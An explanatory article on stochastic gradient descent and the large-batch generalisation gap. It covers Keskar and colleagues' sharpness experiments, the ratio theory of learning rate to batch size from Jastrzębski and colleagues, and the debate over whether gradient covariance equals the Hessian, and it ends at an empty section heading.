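# Three factors influencing minima in SGD: learning rate, batch size and the large-batch generalisation gap

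## Learning rate, batch size and the large-batch generalisation gap

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard method for training neural networks. It changes a network's weights in many small steps, each computed from a random sample of the training data called a batch. The learning rate scales the length of each step, and the batch size is the number of examples in the sample. Since the 1990s, practitioners have noticed that networks trained with large batches often do worse on new data than networks trained with small ones, even when both fit the training data about equally well. This difference is called the large-batch generalisation gap.

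Researchers disagree about the cause of the large-batch generalisation gap. In *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD*, Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues (2017) attributed it to the ratio of learning rate to batch size, together with how gradients vary between training examples. Others blame short training, poor tuning or the limits of numerical stability. The cause matters in practice because large batches are the easiest way to spread training over many processors.

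### Training by stochastic gradient descent

θ denotes the full list of a network's weights. A loss function measures how far the network's output is from the correct answer on one training example, and the training loss L(θ) is its average over all N examples. The gradient of L gives the rate at which L changes as each weight increases, so a small enough step against the gradient lowers the loss.

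Computing the exact gradient takes a pass through all N examples for a single move. SGD instead draws B examples at random, averages their gradients and makes the update

θ ← θ − η × (average gradient over the batch),

where η is the learning rate and B the batch size. One update is a step. One pass through the training set is an epoch, which comes to N/B steps. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images, so an epoch holds about 195 steps at B = 256 and only ten at B = 5,000. Two runs with the same number of epochs can differ twentyfold in the number of times the weights change.

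Gradient noise is the difference between a batch's gradient and the gradient over the whole training set. It averages to zero and shrinks as the batch grows, like the error of any sample mean. If single-example gradients have covariance matrix C, the noise has a covariance of about C/B, as long as the batch size B is much smaller than the training set size N. Increasing the batch from 256 examples to 5,000 cuts the typical size of the noise by a factor of about 4.4.

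Practitioners rarely use the plain SGD update. Momentum adds a fraction of the previous update to the current one, so updates build up in directions where successive gradients agree and cancel out where they alternate. Adam, a popular variant of SGD, keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares, and uses them to set a separate step size for each weight. *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (He, Xue and colleagues, 2021) surveys these variants. For all these optimisers, the usual measure of performance in image and speech classification is test accuracy, the percentage of correct answers on examples not used in training.

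### Curvature and the width of a minimum

The rival explanations all refer to the shape of the loss around the point where training ends. The simplest example is a network with one weight and a bowl-shaped loss, L(θ) = ½hθ². Its minimum is at θ = 0, its slope is hθ, and its second derivative, the curvature, is h everywhere. Moving the weight from 0 to 0.1 raises the loss by 0.005 if h = 1 and by 0.5 if h = 100. The loss stays below a tolerance ε as long as |θ| is less than √(2ε/h), so a bowl with a hundred times the curvature is a tenth as wide.

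Curvature also affects how far SGD moves in one step. Without noise, a step takes θ to (1 − ηh)θ. At η = 0.01, one step reaches the bottom of the sharp bowl (h = 100) but covers only one per cent of the distance to the bottom of the flat bowl (h = 1).

Real networks have thousands to billions of weights, so the second derivatives of the loss form a matrix, the Hessian H, with one entry for every pair of weights. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions along which the loss, close to a minimum, behaves like separate one-weight bowls, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures of those bowls. Sharpness usually means the largest eigenvalue, which is the curvature in the steepest direction. Jastrzębski and colleagues measure width in their theory by the trace, the sum of all the eigenvalues, with a low trace meaning a wide minimum. The two measures can rank minima differently, since a minimum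 with eigenvalues 100, 1 and 1 has a larger top eigenvalue but a smaller trace than one with eigenvalues 40, 40 and 40 (102 against 120).

### Why large batches matter, and two meanings of the gap

The gradients of the examples in a batch do not depend on one another, so different processors can compute them at the same time, which is called data parallelism. Shallue, Lee and colleagues (2019) point out in *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training* that in an idealised system, where communication between processors takes no time, training time depends only on the number of steps and not on the batch size. Steps must run one after another, so larger batches are the obvious way to use more hardware, provided that they reduce the number of steps. In real systems, communication does take time because the processors must combine their gradients at every step, and this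 also favours giving each processor a large share of work between exchanges.

Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, use a simple model to show how many steps a large batch must save to make training faster. If small-batch training uses its processors at 20% efficiency, large-batch training uses them at 100%, and the large batch is ten times the size of the small one, the large-batch run finishes sooner only if it needs fewer than half as many steps. Even then, the faster run is not worthwhile if it produces a worse network.

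Papers on this subject use "generalisation gap" in two senses. In learning theory, it usually means the difference between a network's performance on training data and its performance on test data. In the large-batch literature, it means the difference in test accuracy between a network trained with small batches and one trained with large batches. For example, one of Keskar and colleagues' networks reached 99.10% accuracy on the training set and 63.08% on the test set when trained with small batches, a train-test gap of 36 points. When trained with large batches, it reached 57.81% on the test set, about five points lower. Keskar and colleagues study this five-point difference and treat the train-test gap as a matter of network design.

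### The older idea that flat minima generalise

The explanation that Keskar and colleagues proposed rests on an idea from the 1990s. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber argued that a network whose weights lie in a wide, flat region of the loss should do well on new data. They presented the idea in a conference paper, *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, and then more fully in a journal article, *Flat Minima* (1997).

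Their argument depends on how long a description of a trained network's weights must be. Weights in a sharp minimum must be written with more digits than those in a flat one, because a small rounding error spoils the fit. In the one-weight bowl, if the loss may rise by at most ε, the weight needs a precision of √(2ε/h). The number of bits required is minus the base-2 logarithm of that precision, which is ½ log₂ h plus a constant, so a hundredfold increase in curvature adds about 3.3 bits per weight. The principle of minimum description length holds that, among models that fit the data, those with shorter descriptions tend to generalise better. There are few short descriptions, so a short one is unlikely to fit the training set by accident.

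Hochreiter and Schmidhuber turned the argument into an algorithm. They placed a box around each set of weights with tolerable error. The box's half-width along each axis is the largest change that weight can take, with all the others changing too, before the error becomes too large. The number of bits is minus the logarithm of the box's volume, up to a constant. Their method minimised the training error plus a multiple of this number. In one test with 200 noisy training points, where no classifier could get its error below 9.27%, ten networks with ordinary training ended 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above that minimum, while ten trained with their method ended 0.00 to 0.25 points above it.

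Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's experiments were tiny by present standards, and their theory needs an assumption about the world as well as the network, namely that a good model of the true relation does not require exact weights. They also did not study batch size. They searched for flat minima deliberately, by adding a term to the loss, whereas Keskar and colleagues proposed that small-batch training reaches them without such a term.

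### What Keskar and colleagues found

Researchers had reported worse results from large batches before 2016; *Train longer, generalize better* (Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry, 2017) cites work by Yann LeCun and colleagues from 1998. Keskar and colleagues added a systematic comparison and a measurement of the minima. They trained six networks: two fully connected ones, on the handwritten digits of MNIST and the speech recordings of TIMIT, and four convolutional ones, a shallow and a deep design on each of CIFAR-10 and the 100-class CIFAR-100. The small batch was always 256 examples. The large batch was 10% of the training set, or 6,000 examples for MNIST, 5,000 for the CIFAR sets and about 72,000 for TIMIT. They used the Adam optimiser for both batch sizes. They ran each configuration five times from different random starting points and continued every run until the loss stopped improving.

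To compare the minima they needed a measure of sharpness that they could afford, since computing the Hessian's eigenvalues was too expensive for them. Theirs asks how much the loss can rise within a small box around the solution. Each weight θᵢ may move by at most ε(|θᵢ| + 1) in either direction, with ε set to 0.001 or 0.0005, and

box sharpness = 100 × (highest loss in the box − loss at the solution) / (1 + loss at the solution).

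For the one-weight bowl with its minimum at zero, box sharpness equals 50hε², so it is proportional to the curvature. Keskar and colleagues note that in a large network it is related to the largest eigenvalue of H when ε is small. They searched each box with only ten iterations of a standard optimiser, so the values are, if anything, too low. The table gives averages over the five runs, with box sharpness at ε = 0.001.

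| Network and data | Test accuracy, B = 256 | Test accuracy, B = 10% of data | Difference (points) | Box sharpness, B = 256 | Box sharpness, B = 10% of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.03% | 97.81% | 0.22 | 1.23 | 205 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT | 64.02% | 59.45% | 4.57 | 1.39 | 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.04% | 77.26% | 2.78 | 28.6 | 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.24% | 87.26% | 1.98 | 8.68 | 925 |
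| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.58% | 46.45% | 3.13 | 29.9 | 259 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.08% | 57.81% | 5.27 | 12.8 | 422 |

Large batches generalised worse on all six networks, and their minima were roughly 9 to 220 times sharper. The deep CIFAR-10 network's large-batch minimum had a sharpness of 925. Its training loss was close to zero, but changing the weights by about a thousandth could push the loss above nine, whereas guessing evenly among ten classes gives a loss of 2.3. The loss around such minima rose steeply only within a small subspace, about 5% of the dimensions in the example Keskar and colleagues give. When they repeated the measurement in random 100-dimensional slices of weight space, the large-batch minima were still 12 to 84 times sharper.

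Underfitting does not explain the difference. Large-batch training accuracy was above 99.5% on five of the six networks, and on three of them it was higher than the small-batch figure. On the sixth, trained on TIMIT, it averaged 98.35% and varied widely between runs. Test accuracy also did not peak and then fall during training, as it does in textbook overfitting, so stopping the large-batch runs early would not have helped.

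Keskar and colleagues ran two further experiments on how the runs diverge. In the first, they trained two of the networks for 100 epochs at a range of batch sizes. Test accuracy dropped markedly beyond a threshold of about 500 examples for the shallow CIFAR-10 network and about 15,000 for TIMIT. In the second, a warm-start experiment, they trained a network with batches of 256 for 100 epochs, saved the weights after every epoch, and started a new 100-epoch large-batch run from each of the 100 saved points. Runs started from the first few epochs had the usual poor accuracy and high sharpness, while those started from later epochs had better accuracy and reached flatter minima.

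Keskar and colleagues explain this by the noise in small-batch steps. In their account, the noise pushes the weights out of sharp basins until they reach one too wide for it to push them out, and a large-batch run that starts in that wide basin descends to its minimum. Two other measurements are consistent with this explanation. Small-batch solutions lay 3 to 10 times farther from the starting point than large-batch ones. The two kinds of run also had similar sharpness early in training, while the loss was high, and differed only as the loss fell.

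Later work that measured the largest Hessian eigenvalue itself confirms the direction of the effect. Balsubramani (2026), in *Exact information accounting for SGD methods*, found on two CIFAR-10 networks that a larger batch gave a sharper endpoint and a wider train-test gap. The size of the effect varies a good deal. In *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026), the largest eigenvalue of a small fully connected network settled at about 191 with batches of 50 and 207 with batches of 1,000, a difference of less than 10%.

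### What the experiment leaves open

The evidence that sharpness causes the poor accuracy is weaker than the table suggests. Across the six networks, the rise in sharpness does not track the loss of accuracy. On MNIST, box sharpness rose more than 160-fold while accuracy fell by a fifth of a point, though MNIST leaves little room for a larger drop. On the shallow CIFAR-100 network, sharpness rose about ninefold while accuracy fell by three points. Keskar and colleagues' own attempts at a remedy give stronger reason for doubt. In one, they added a penalty that kept each large-batch update close to the current weights. On TIMIT this raised test accuracy from 59.45% to 61.94%, but box sharpness tripled, from 311 to 928. In another, they trained on randomly flipped, rotated and shifted images. Large batches then roughly matched small ones, ahead on both deep networks and 1 to 1.5 points behind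 on the shallow ones, but box sharpness was still between 104 and 469. So the accuracy gap can shrink a great deal while the minima remain sharp. The sharpness measure itself is also disputed, because rescaling a network's weights can change its sharpness without changing its predictions.

The cause of the sharpness is just as uncertain, because the runs differed in more than batch size. Keskar and colleagues state no learning rates, but Shallue and colleagues report that Keskar's group used the same learning rate η for both batch sizes. Increasing the batch size B from 256 examples to 5,000 therefore also divided the ratio η/B by about 20, and on TIMIT the ratio fell by a factor of about 280. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the sharpness came from the large batch itself or from a learning rate too low for that batch size.

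Shallue and colleagues raise a second confound, batch normalisation, which all six networks used. This technique rescales the signals inside a network by their mean and spread over the current batch. They presume that the large-batch runs computed these statistics over the whole large batch. If so, the large-batch and small-batch runs were minimising slightly different functions.

The number of steps differed as well. Keskar and colleagues trained until the loss stopped improving, which partly addresses this, but further steps could still have changed test accuracy. The warm-start experiment has the same weakness. On CIFAR-10, fifty epochs at B = 256 amount to nearly 10,000 steps, against 1,000 steps in a hundred epochs at B = 5,000. A large-batch run with a late warm start therefore begins in a flatter region but also benefits from many more updates, and the experiment does not separate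 the two effects.

There are four competing explanations for these results. Jastrzębski and colleagues argue that the ratio of learning rate to batch size, η/B, sets the strength of the noise in SGD and therefore the width of the minimum it finds. Hoffer and colleagues, and later Shallue and colleagues, argue that large batches do little harm in themselves, and that the large-batch runs that did worse had too few steps or badly chosen settings. A third explanation, based on stability, is that SGD with a given learning rate and batch size cannot settle in a minimum whose curvature exceeds some limit, and that smaller batches lower this limit. The fourth is that the noise acts on average like an extra penalty term in the loss, which steers training towards flatter regions.

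## The ratio theory: gradient noise and the width of minima

Jastrzębski and colleagues replace the discrete steps of SGD with a continuous random motion in which learning rate and batch size appear only as the ratio η/B, then work out how that motion behaves near a minimum. The 2017 version of their paper and the largely rewritten 2018 version make different assumptions about the noise, so they give two different arguments for wide minima, which need to be checked separately.

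### From batches to a stochastic differential equation

The noise in a batch gradient has a covariance of about C/B, and by the central limit theorem it is approximately Gaussian when B is large. The exact factor for a batch drawn without repeats is 1/B − 1/N rather than 1/B, because a batch that contains the whole training set has no error. With N = 50,000 the correction is 1% at B = 500 and 10% at B = 5,000. If g(θ) is the gradient over the whole training set, one step of SGD is

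θ ← θ − η g(θ) + (η/√B) ε,

where ε is Gaussian noise with mean zero and covariance C.

A stochastic differential equation (SDE) describes a quantity that drifts and jitters continuously. Jastrzębski and colleagues use

dθ = −g(θ) dt + √(η/B) R(θ) dW.

Here dW is the increment of a Brownian motion, a Gaussian random vector with variance dt in every direction, and R is a matrix square root of the gradient covariance (RRᵀ = C). The usual way to simulate such an equation, the Euler–Maruyama method, holds g and R constant over a short time Δt. It moves θ by −g(θ)Δt and adds Gaussian noise with covariance (η/B)CΔt. With Δt = η, the drift is −ηg(θ) and the noise has covariance η²C/B, which is exactly the SGD step above.

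SGD is a simulation of the SDE in which each step covers η units of time. The learning rate η and batch size B appear in the equation only as the ratio η/B. But η alone determines how coarse the simulation is, and when η is too large, the SDE no longer approximates SGD well.

Others had already modelled SGD with an SDE, but Jastrzębski and colleagues stress that runs with different η and B but the same ratio η/B simulate the same equation. Wang (2017), in *Asymptotic Analysis via Stochastic Differential Equations of Gradient Descent Algorithms*, independently derived an equation with the same factor √(η/B). Wang also proved that as η shrinks and B grows while remaining a small share of N, the position of SGD approaches the path of noiseless gradient descent plus √(η/B) times a random process that does not depend on η or B.

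### Equal ratios on the epoch axis

An epoch has N/B steps of η time units each, so it covers ηN/B units. Two runs with the same ratio η/B cover the same amount of SDE time per epoch, so their learning curves should match when plotted against epochs, though not when plotted against steps. The prediction is about the distribution of outcomes, since two runs that draw different batches will not end at identical weights.

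The table shows this calculation for N = 50,000. Drift per epoch is the number of steps times η, which is how far the weights would move under a constant gradient of size one. Noise per epoch is the number of steps times η²/B, in multiples of C.

| η | B | Steps per epoch | Drift per epoch | Noise per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 200 | 250 | 100 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 200 | 250 | 50 | 0.05 |
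| 0.1 | 200 | 250 | 25 | 0.0125 |

The run with (0.4, 200) takes a quarter as many steps per epoch as the run with (0.1, 50), but has the same drift and noise per epoch. The run with (0.2, 200) instead follows the rule Hoffer and colleagues used, which multiplies the learning rate by the square root of the factor by which the batch size grows. This keeps the noise in each step constant, at η²/B = 0.0002, but the noise in each epoch falls to a quarter because there are a quarter as many steps.

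The last row keeps the learning rate fixed as the batch grows, as Keskar and colleagues did. Training four times as long would restore its drift to 100 but raise its noise only to 0.05. If the ratio theory is right, extra epochs cannot fully make up for a low ratio. This prediction distinguishes the theory from the view that large batches merely get too few steps.

### The expected loss near a minimum

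The SDE describes the whole of training, but to connect the ratio to the width of a minimum, Jastrzębski and colleagues make two assumptions about the final phase. They assume that the weights have arrived in a quadratic bowl whose lowest point θ* has zero loss, since large networks can usually fit their training data completely:

L(θ) = ½(θ − θ*)ᵀ H (θ − θ*).

They also assume that the gradient covariance equals the Hessian, C = H. (They print the bowl without its factor of ½, but their later formulas include it.)

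Under these assumptions the problem splits into one-weight problems, one for each eigenvector of H. Let z be the displacement from the minimum along an eigenvector with curvature λ. The slope there is λz and the gradient noise has variance λ/B per step, so

dz = −λz dt + √(ηλ/B) dW.

This is an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, the standard model of a particle that random kicks disturb and a spring pulls back. In a short time dt, the pull reduces the average of z² by 2λ E(z²) dt, where E denotes an average over the noise, and the kicks increase it by (ηλ/B) dt. The two balance when

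E(z²) = η/(2B).

A steep direction pulls the weights back harder than a shallow one, but C = H also makes the noise in that direction stronger by the same factor. The curvature therefore cancels out, and the weights have the same spread in every direction.

The average loss from one direction is ½λ E(z²) = ηλ/(4B). Adding up all the directions gives the central formula of the theory:

E(L) = (η/4B) Tr(H),

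where Tr(H) is the trace of the Hessian. For η/B = 0.002 and Tr(H) = 100, the expected loss is 0.05. If another run has twice the ratio and the same expected loss, its trace must be 50.

### What the formula implies about the choice of minimum

Jastrzębski and colleagues state the inference most explicitly in a shorter conference version of the paper, *Width of Minima Reached by Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2018). They write that if two runs have different ratios and the same expected final loss, the run with the higher ratio "must have found a different minimum, and indeed one that is wider".

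The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion assumes that the losses are equal, and nothing in the derivation makes them equal. Suppose a run is in the bowl with trace 100 at η/B = 0.002, and someone doubles the learning rate. The weights jitter more, and the formula gives an expected loss of 0.10, up from 0.05. The trace stays at 100 because the weights are still in the same bowl. It falls to 50 only if some other process moves the run to a wider bowl and brings the loss back to 0.05.

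The derivation does not include a process by which SGD selects wide basins. It assumes that training has already reached a minimum and describes the motion inside that one basin. The formula therefore only constrains pairs of runs with equal loss, though it is compatible with such a selection mechanism. An experiment that finds wider minima at higher ratios supports the claim that the ratio affects width, but any mechanism that favours wide minima when the noise is strong would produce the same result.

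Learning rate decay weakens the constraint further. Most training runs cut the learning rate towards the end, often by a factor of 100 or more. η/B is then close to zero, so the formula gives an expected loss close to zero for any moderate trace, and equal final losses are weak evidence about width. If the high ratio earlier in training led the run to a wide basin, the explanation for the width has to come from that earlier phase.

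### Isotropic noise and the odds between two minima

Jastrzębski and colleagues do compare basins in one argument, which was the main theoretical result of the 2017 version and became a special case in 2018. They replace the zero-loss bowl and the assumption C = H with the assumption that the noise is isotropic, meaning equally strong in every direction and at every point (C = σ²I, where I is the identity matrix). They also assume that η/B is very small and that training continues long enough to reach equilibrium.

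With T = ησ²/B, the SDE becomes dθ = −g(θ) dt + √T dW. This is the equation for a particle in a landscape L at a temperature proportional to T. Let P(θ) be the probability density of finding the weights at θ. At equilibrium the downhill flow of probability, P times g, exactly cancels the spreading due to noise, (T/2) times the gradient of P. The solution is a Gibbs distribution,

P(θ) ∝ exp(−2L(θ)/T).

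The 2018 version mistakenly prints exp(−L/2T) with the same definition of T, while the 2017 version has the correct constant. The error can be checked on a quadratic loss in one weight, L = hz²/2, where h is the curvature and z is the distance from the minimum. Balancing the gradient against the noise gives E(z²) = T/(2h), which is the variance of the Gaussian exp(−2L/T) = exp(−hz²/T). The printed formula gives a variance of 2T/h, which is four times too large.

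To compare two minima A and B, Jastrzębski and colleagues approximate each by a quadratic bowl and add up the probability in it. With the constant corrected, the odds are

p_A/p_B = √(det H_B / det H_A) × exp(2(L_B − L_A)/T),

where det H is the determinant, the product of the curvatures. The square root measures how much room each basin has, and the exponential measures how much deeper one is than the other. Raising T weakens the effect of depth and leaves the effect of width unchanged, so a higher ratio η/B favours the wide minimum.

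For example, a one-weight loss might have a wide minimum of curvature 1 and a sharp minimum of curvature 100 that is deeper by 0.01. The odds in favour of the wide minimum are then 10 × exp(−0.02/T).

| T | Odds for the wide minimum | Odds with the printed constant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.00000002 | 0.07 |
| 0.01 | 1.4 | 6.1 |
| 0.1 | 8.2 | 9.5 |

At the lowest temperature the run almost certainly ends in the sharp, deep minimum, and at the highest it is eight times as likely to end in the wide one. The two are equally likely at T ≈ 0.0087. The misprint has the same effect as multiplying the temperature by four, so it moves this crossing point to about 0.0022, but higher temperatures still favour the wide minimum. The small-T approximation is questionable in the last row, where the average loss in each bowl is T/4 = 0.025 above its lowest point. This is more than the difference in depth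 between the bowls, and the odds are reliable only if a much higher barrier separates them.

In a large network the width term can dominate because it depends on the product of the curvatures. If one minimum is 1% sharper than another in each of 1,000 directions, the square root alone favours the flatter one by about 145 to 1. Real minima also have many directions with almost no curvature, which brings the determinant close to zero, and the formula breaks down. Jastrzębski and colleagues acknowledge this in the 2017 version and rely instead on the more general statement that SGD at equilibrium is more likely to be in a region of larger volume.

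The Gibbs argument describes a real selection mechanism, but its assumptions are far from the conditions of ordinary training. Gradient noise in neural networks is much stronger in some directions than in others. Reaching equilibrium also takes a very long time. Wang estimates that the time SGD needs to leave a local minimum grows exponentially with a power of B/η. This slowness matters when the learning rate falls during training. Jastrzębski and colleagues suggest in 2017 that SGD then favours width early and depth later. In the example above, a run that stayed in equilibrium as T fell from 0.1 to 0.001 would end up in the sharp minimum. A real run may instead get trapped in the wide one when the noise becomes too weak to carry it over the barrier. By 2018 Jastrzębski and colleagues call the assumptions too restrictive to apply directly to practice, and the conference version omits the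 Gibbs argument.

The Gibbs argument also cannot supply the selection mechanism that the loss formula lacks, because the loss formula assumes noise that is stronger in steep directions, while the Gibbs distribution assumes isotropic noise. With isotropic noise, each direction adds T/4 to the average loss whatever its curvature, so a wide and a sharp basin have the same expected loss above their lowest points. We therefore cannot infer anything about the trace from equal losses.

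Noise that follows the curvature may favour wide minima in another way. If C = H, the distribution of weights has the same spread in every basin, so the weights escape a narrow basin more easily than a wide one. This kind of escape is an effect of the noise's shape, and Jastrzębski and colleagues took their second assumption from work on it.

### The third factor, and what happens without C = H

The third factor in *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD*, after learning rate and batch size, changed between the paper's two versions. In the 2017 version it was the gradient variance, and the main argument assumed isotropic noise, for which a single number σ² describes the whole covariance matrix C. In the 2018 version it was the full gradient covariance matrix. But the main formula in that version, (η/4B) Tr(H), contains the Hessian H instead of C, because it assumes C = H.

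Wang's more general analysis shows how much depends on that replacement. Wang keeps the quadratic bowl but allows any covariance C. At equilibrium the weights have a covariance of (η/B)Γ around the minimum, where the matrix Γ satisfies

ΓH + HΓ = C.

Taking the trace of both sides gives Tr(HΓ) = ½Tr(C). The average loss above the minimum is ½(η/B) Tr(HΓ), which equals

(η/4B) Tr(C).

The Hessian no longer appears in the average loss. In the one-weight bowl, noise of variance c gives a spread of E(z²) = ηc/(2Bh), and so an average loss of ½h × ηc/(2Bh) = ηc/(4B). A sharper bowl raises the loss more for a given displacement but also keeps the displacements smaller, and the two effects cancel exactly.

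This removes the basis for inferring width from loss. If a run with twice the ratio has the same expected loss, then Tr(C) must be half as large, but Tr(H) could be anything. Luo and Wang (2020) make this objection in *How Many Factors Influence Minima in SGD?* and treat the formula of Jastrzębski and colleagues as a special case. Curvature does appear in a second formula by Wang, which gives the average squared length of the gradient near a minimum as (η/2B) Tr(CH). Luo and Wang therefore count four factors: learning rate, batch size, gradient covariance and Hessian.

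They tested the assumption on ResNet-56, a 56-layer image network, trained on CIFAR-10 for 125 epochs with nine combinations of learning rate and batch size. They cut the learning rate tenfold after 60 epochs and again after 100. The loss was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predicted class probabilities are from the true ones. The table gives averages over five runs, ordered by starting ratio, with both traces in millions.

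| Starting η/B | Starting η | B | Tr(H) | Tr(C) | Tr(H)/Tr(C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00016 | 0.08 | 500 | 63.3 | 9.5 | 6.6 |
| 0.0004 | 0.08 | 200 | 31.9 | 10.3 | 3.1 |
| 0.0004 | 0.2 | 500 | 35.3 | 4.3 | 8.3 |
| 0.0008 | 0.08 | 100 | 22.4 | 9.5 | 2.4 |
| 0.001 | 0.2 | 200 | 33.9 | 4.1 | 8.3 |
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 500 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 10.1 |
| 0.002 | 0.2 | 100 | 44.4 | 5.5 | 8.1 |
| 0.0025 | 0.5 | 200 | 41.1 | 3.5 | 11.8 |
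| 0.005 | 0.5 | 100 | 45.6 | 4.6 | 10.0 |

The trace of the Hessian is 2.4 to 11.8 times that of the covariance. A constant factor would matter little to the theory. If C were always a tenth of H, the expected loss would be a tenth as large, but doubling the ratio at equal loss would still halve Tr(H). The theory has a problem because the factor varies almost fivefold between runs, and mostly with the learning rate, which is one of the two quantities in the ratio.

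The Hessian traces raise another problem for the theory. At B = 100, raising the starting learning rate from 0.08 to 0.5 doubles Tr(H), so the minimum becomes narrower by the theory's own measure as the ratio rises. But at a learning rate of 0.08, increasing the batch size from 100 to 500 nearly triples Tr(H), as the theory would suggest. Runs with equal ratios do not always have similar traces. The two at a ratio of 0.0004 have traces of 31.9 and 35.3 million, while the two at 0.001 have traces of 33.9 and 54.2 million.

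Luo and Wang regard the table as evidence that Tr(C) belongs in the loss formula, but the table contains no losses, so it does not test the formula directly. Its traces also cannot be put into the formula unchanged. For the run with η = 0.08 and B = 100, the learning rate had fallen to 0.0008 by the end, so (η/4B) Tr(C) is about 19, while guessing evenly among ten classes gives a loss of only 2.3. Either the traces are on a different scale, such as a sum over examples instead of an average, or the formula fails badly here.

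The results are also inconsistent between loss functions. Luo and Wang report that the two formulas generally agreed when they repeated the experiment with the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. But the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gave a gap of up to twelvefold, is equal to the log loss when each image has one definite label. It is hard to see why the results differed unless the experiments also differed in some other way. The table is a good reason not to assume that C = H, but it is weak evidence of how much the two matrices usually differ.

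### The case for C = H

Jastrzębski and colleagues defend the assumption in an appendix, and their argument depends on the log loss. Let p be the probability that the network gives to the correct label of an example, so that the loss is −log p. Differentiating twice gives

second derivative of −log p = (squared gradient of log p) − (second derivative of p)/p,

where with many weights the squared gradient is a matrix, the gradient times its own transpose. The average of the left side over the training data is the Hessian H. At a minimum the mean gradient is zero, so the average of the squared gradients is C. The matrices are therefore equal if the last term averages to zero. It does so when the labels occur with exactly the probabilities that the network predicts: dividing by p then cancels the weighting by p, and what remains is the second derivative of the sum of all label probabilities.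 That sum is always 1, so its derivatives vanish.

For example, suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time, and a model with one weight w predicts heads with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−w). The loss has curvature p(1 − p), and the gradients have variance 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. At the minimum p = 0.9, so the curvature is also 0.09 and C = H exactly. However, the loss there is 0.325, because no model can predict the individual tosses.

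The coin example shows that the theory's two assumptions are in tension. The argument for C = H works best when the labels are unpredictable, but the bowl in the loss formula has zero loss at its lowest point, which requires the network to predict every label. If the coin always lands heads, the loss keeps falling as w grows and has no minimum at any finite weight. At p = 0.99 the curvature is 0.0099 and the squared gradient of each example is 0.0001, so H is at least 99 times as large as C. A network that is confident and correct on its training data should also tend to have H larger than C, which agrees with the direction of the gap that Luo and Wang measured.

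Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026) make this objection in general form in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature*. Each training image has a fixed label, so the appendix's condition requires the network to give that label a probability of exactly 1. With the usual output layer, this is possible only in the limit of infinitely large weights. They add that C and H have different units. Multiplying the loss by ten multiplies H by ten and C by a hundred, so the two cannot be equal at every scale of the loss. This second objection is weaker for the log loss, whose scale is fixed by the choice of natural logarithms, than for losses such as the squared error.

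Squared error raises the same tension with zero loss. For linear regression with label noise of standard deviation σ, *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD* (2021) derives C = σ²H, so the matrices are proportional but equal only if σ = 1. If σ is zero, the model can fit every label and the gradient noise disappears at the minimum, however curved the loss is there. *Stochastic gradient descent with noise of machine learning type. Part II* (2021) objects to substituting the Hessian for C for this reason. It adds that, under fairly general conditions, the Hessian has negative eigenvalues at points arbitrarily close to a global minimum. A covariance matrix cannot have negative eigenvalues, so the two cannot be equal at those points.

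### Measurements of the two matrices

The theoretical objections would matter less if C and H were close in practice, and several measurements suggest that they are at least closely related. Jastrzębski and colleagues rely partly on *The Anisotropic Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2018), which argues that the two are nearly equal late in training, when noise dominates the mean gradient and the weights are near those of the true model. *Adaptive Inertia* (2020) reports that C was roughly proportional to H and inversely proportional to batch size even in a randomly initialised network, far from any minimum. *Anti-Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) reviews other measurements, in which the match was close for convolutional image networks and reasonably good for a transformer, the type of network used in language models. It also cites Thomas and colleagues,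 who warn that even a slight mismatch between predictions and labels can in theory break the relation.

*Strength of Minibatch Noise in SGD* (2021) finds that near a minimum, the noise covariance is proportional to the Hessian only without weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. Luo and Wang trained their ResNet-56 with weight decay, which may account for part of their gap.

Some of the disagreement comes from terminology. *On the interplay between noise and curvature and its effect on optimization* (Thomas, Pedregosa and colleagues, 2019) traces limitations of earlier work to confusion between the Hessian H, the gradient covariance C and the Fisher matrix. The Fisher matrix is the average squared gradient for labels drawn from the network's own predictions, whereas C uses the actual labels. All three matrices coincide at a minimum where the predictions match the label frequencies,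 as for the biased coin, but can differ elsewhere. A close match between the Hessian and the Fisher matrix therefore does not establish that C = H.

Zhang and colleagues give the most detailed account of how C and H relate when they are not equal. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 with the log loss, they expressed C in terms of the 100 eigenvectors of H with the largest eigenvalues. If the two matrices shared all their eigenvectors, the noise in these directions would be uncorrelated. The average correlation was about 0.07, compared with about 0.2 after they rotated C at random, so the noise is largely but not perfectly aligned with the curvature.

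Zhang and colleagues derive that C is proportional to the average of the squared Hessians of single examples, whereas H is the average of the Hessians. They find that each example's loss curves mainly in one direction. If the amount of curvature is unrelated to that direction, squaring scales every direction by the same factor, so C remains proportional to H. If the examples with the most curvature also tend to curve along the steepest directions of H, squaring gives those directions more weight in C than in H. Within single fully connected layers, the noise variance in a direction of curvature λ grew roughly as λ^γ, with γ between 1 and 2. γ was close to 1 for squared error and larger for the log loss, which the appendix of Jastrzębski and colleagues relies on.

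Such a power law would still link the ratio to the curvature, but with a different measure of width. If C is proportional to H^γ, the expected loss is proportional to η/B times the sum of the λ^γ. The two minima compared earlier, with curvatures (100, 1, 1) and (40, 40, 40), have traces of 102 and 120, so at γ = 1 the first has the lower expected loss at any given ratio. At γ = 2 the sums are 10,002 and 4,800, so the second has the lower expected loss. The exponent also differs from layer to layer, so a single sum over the curvatures may not describe a whole network.

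## Experiments on the ratio of learning rate to batch size

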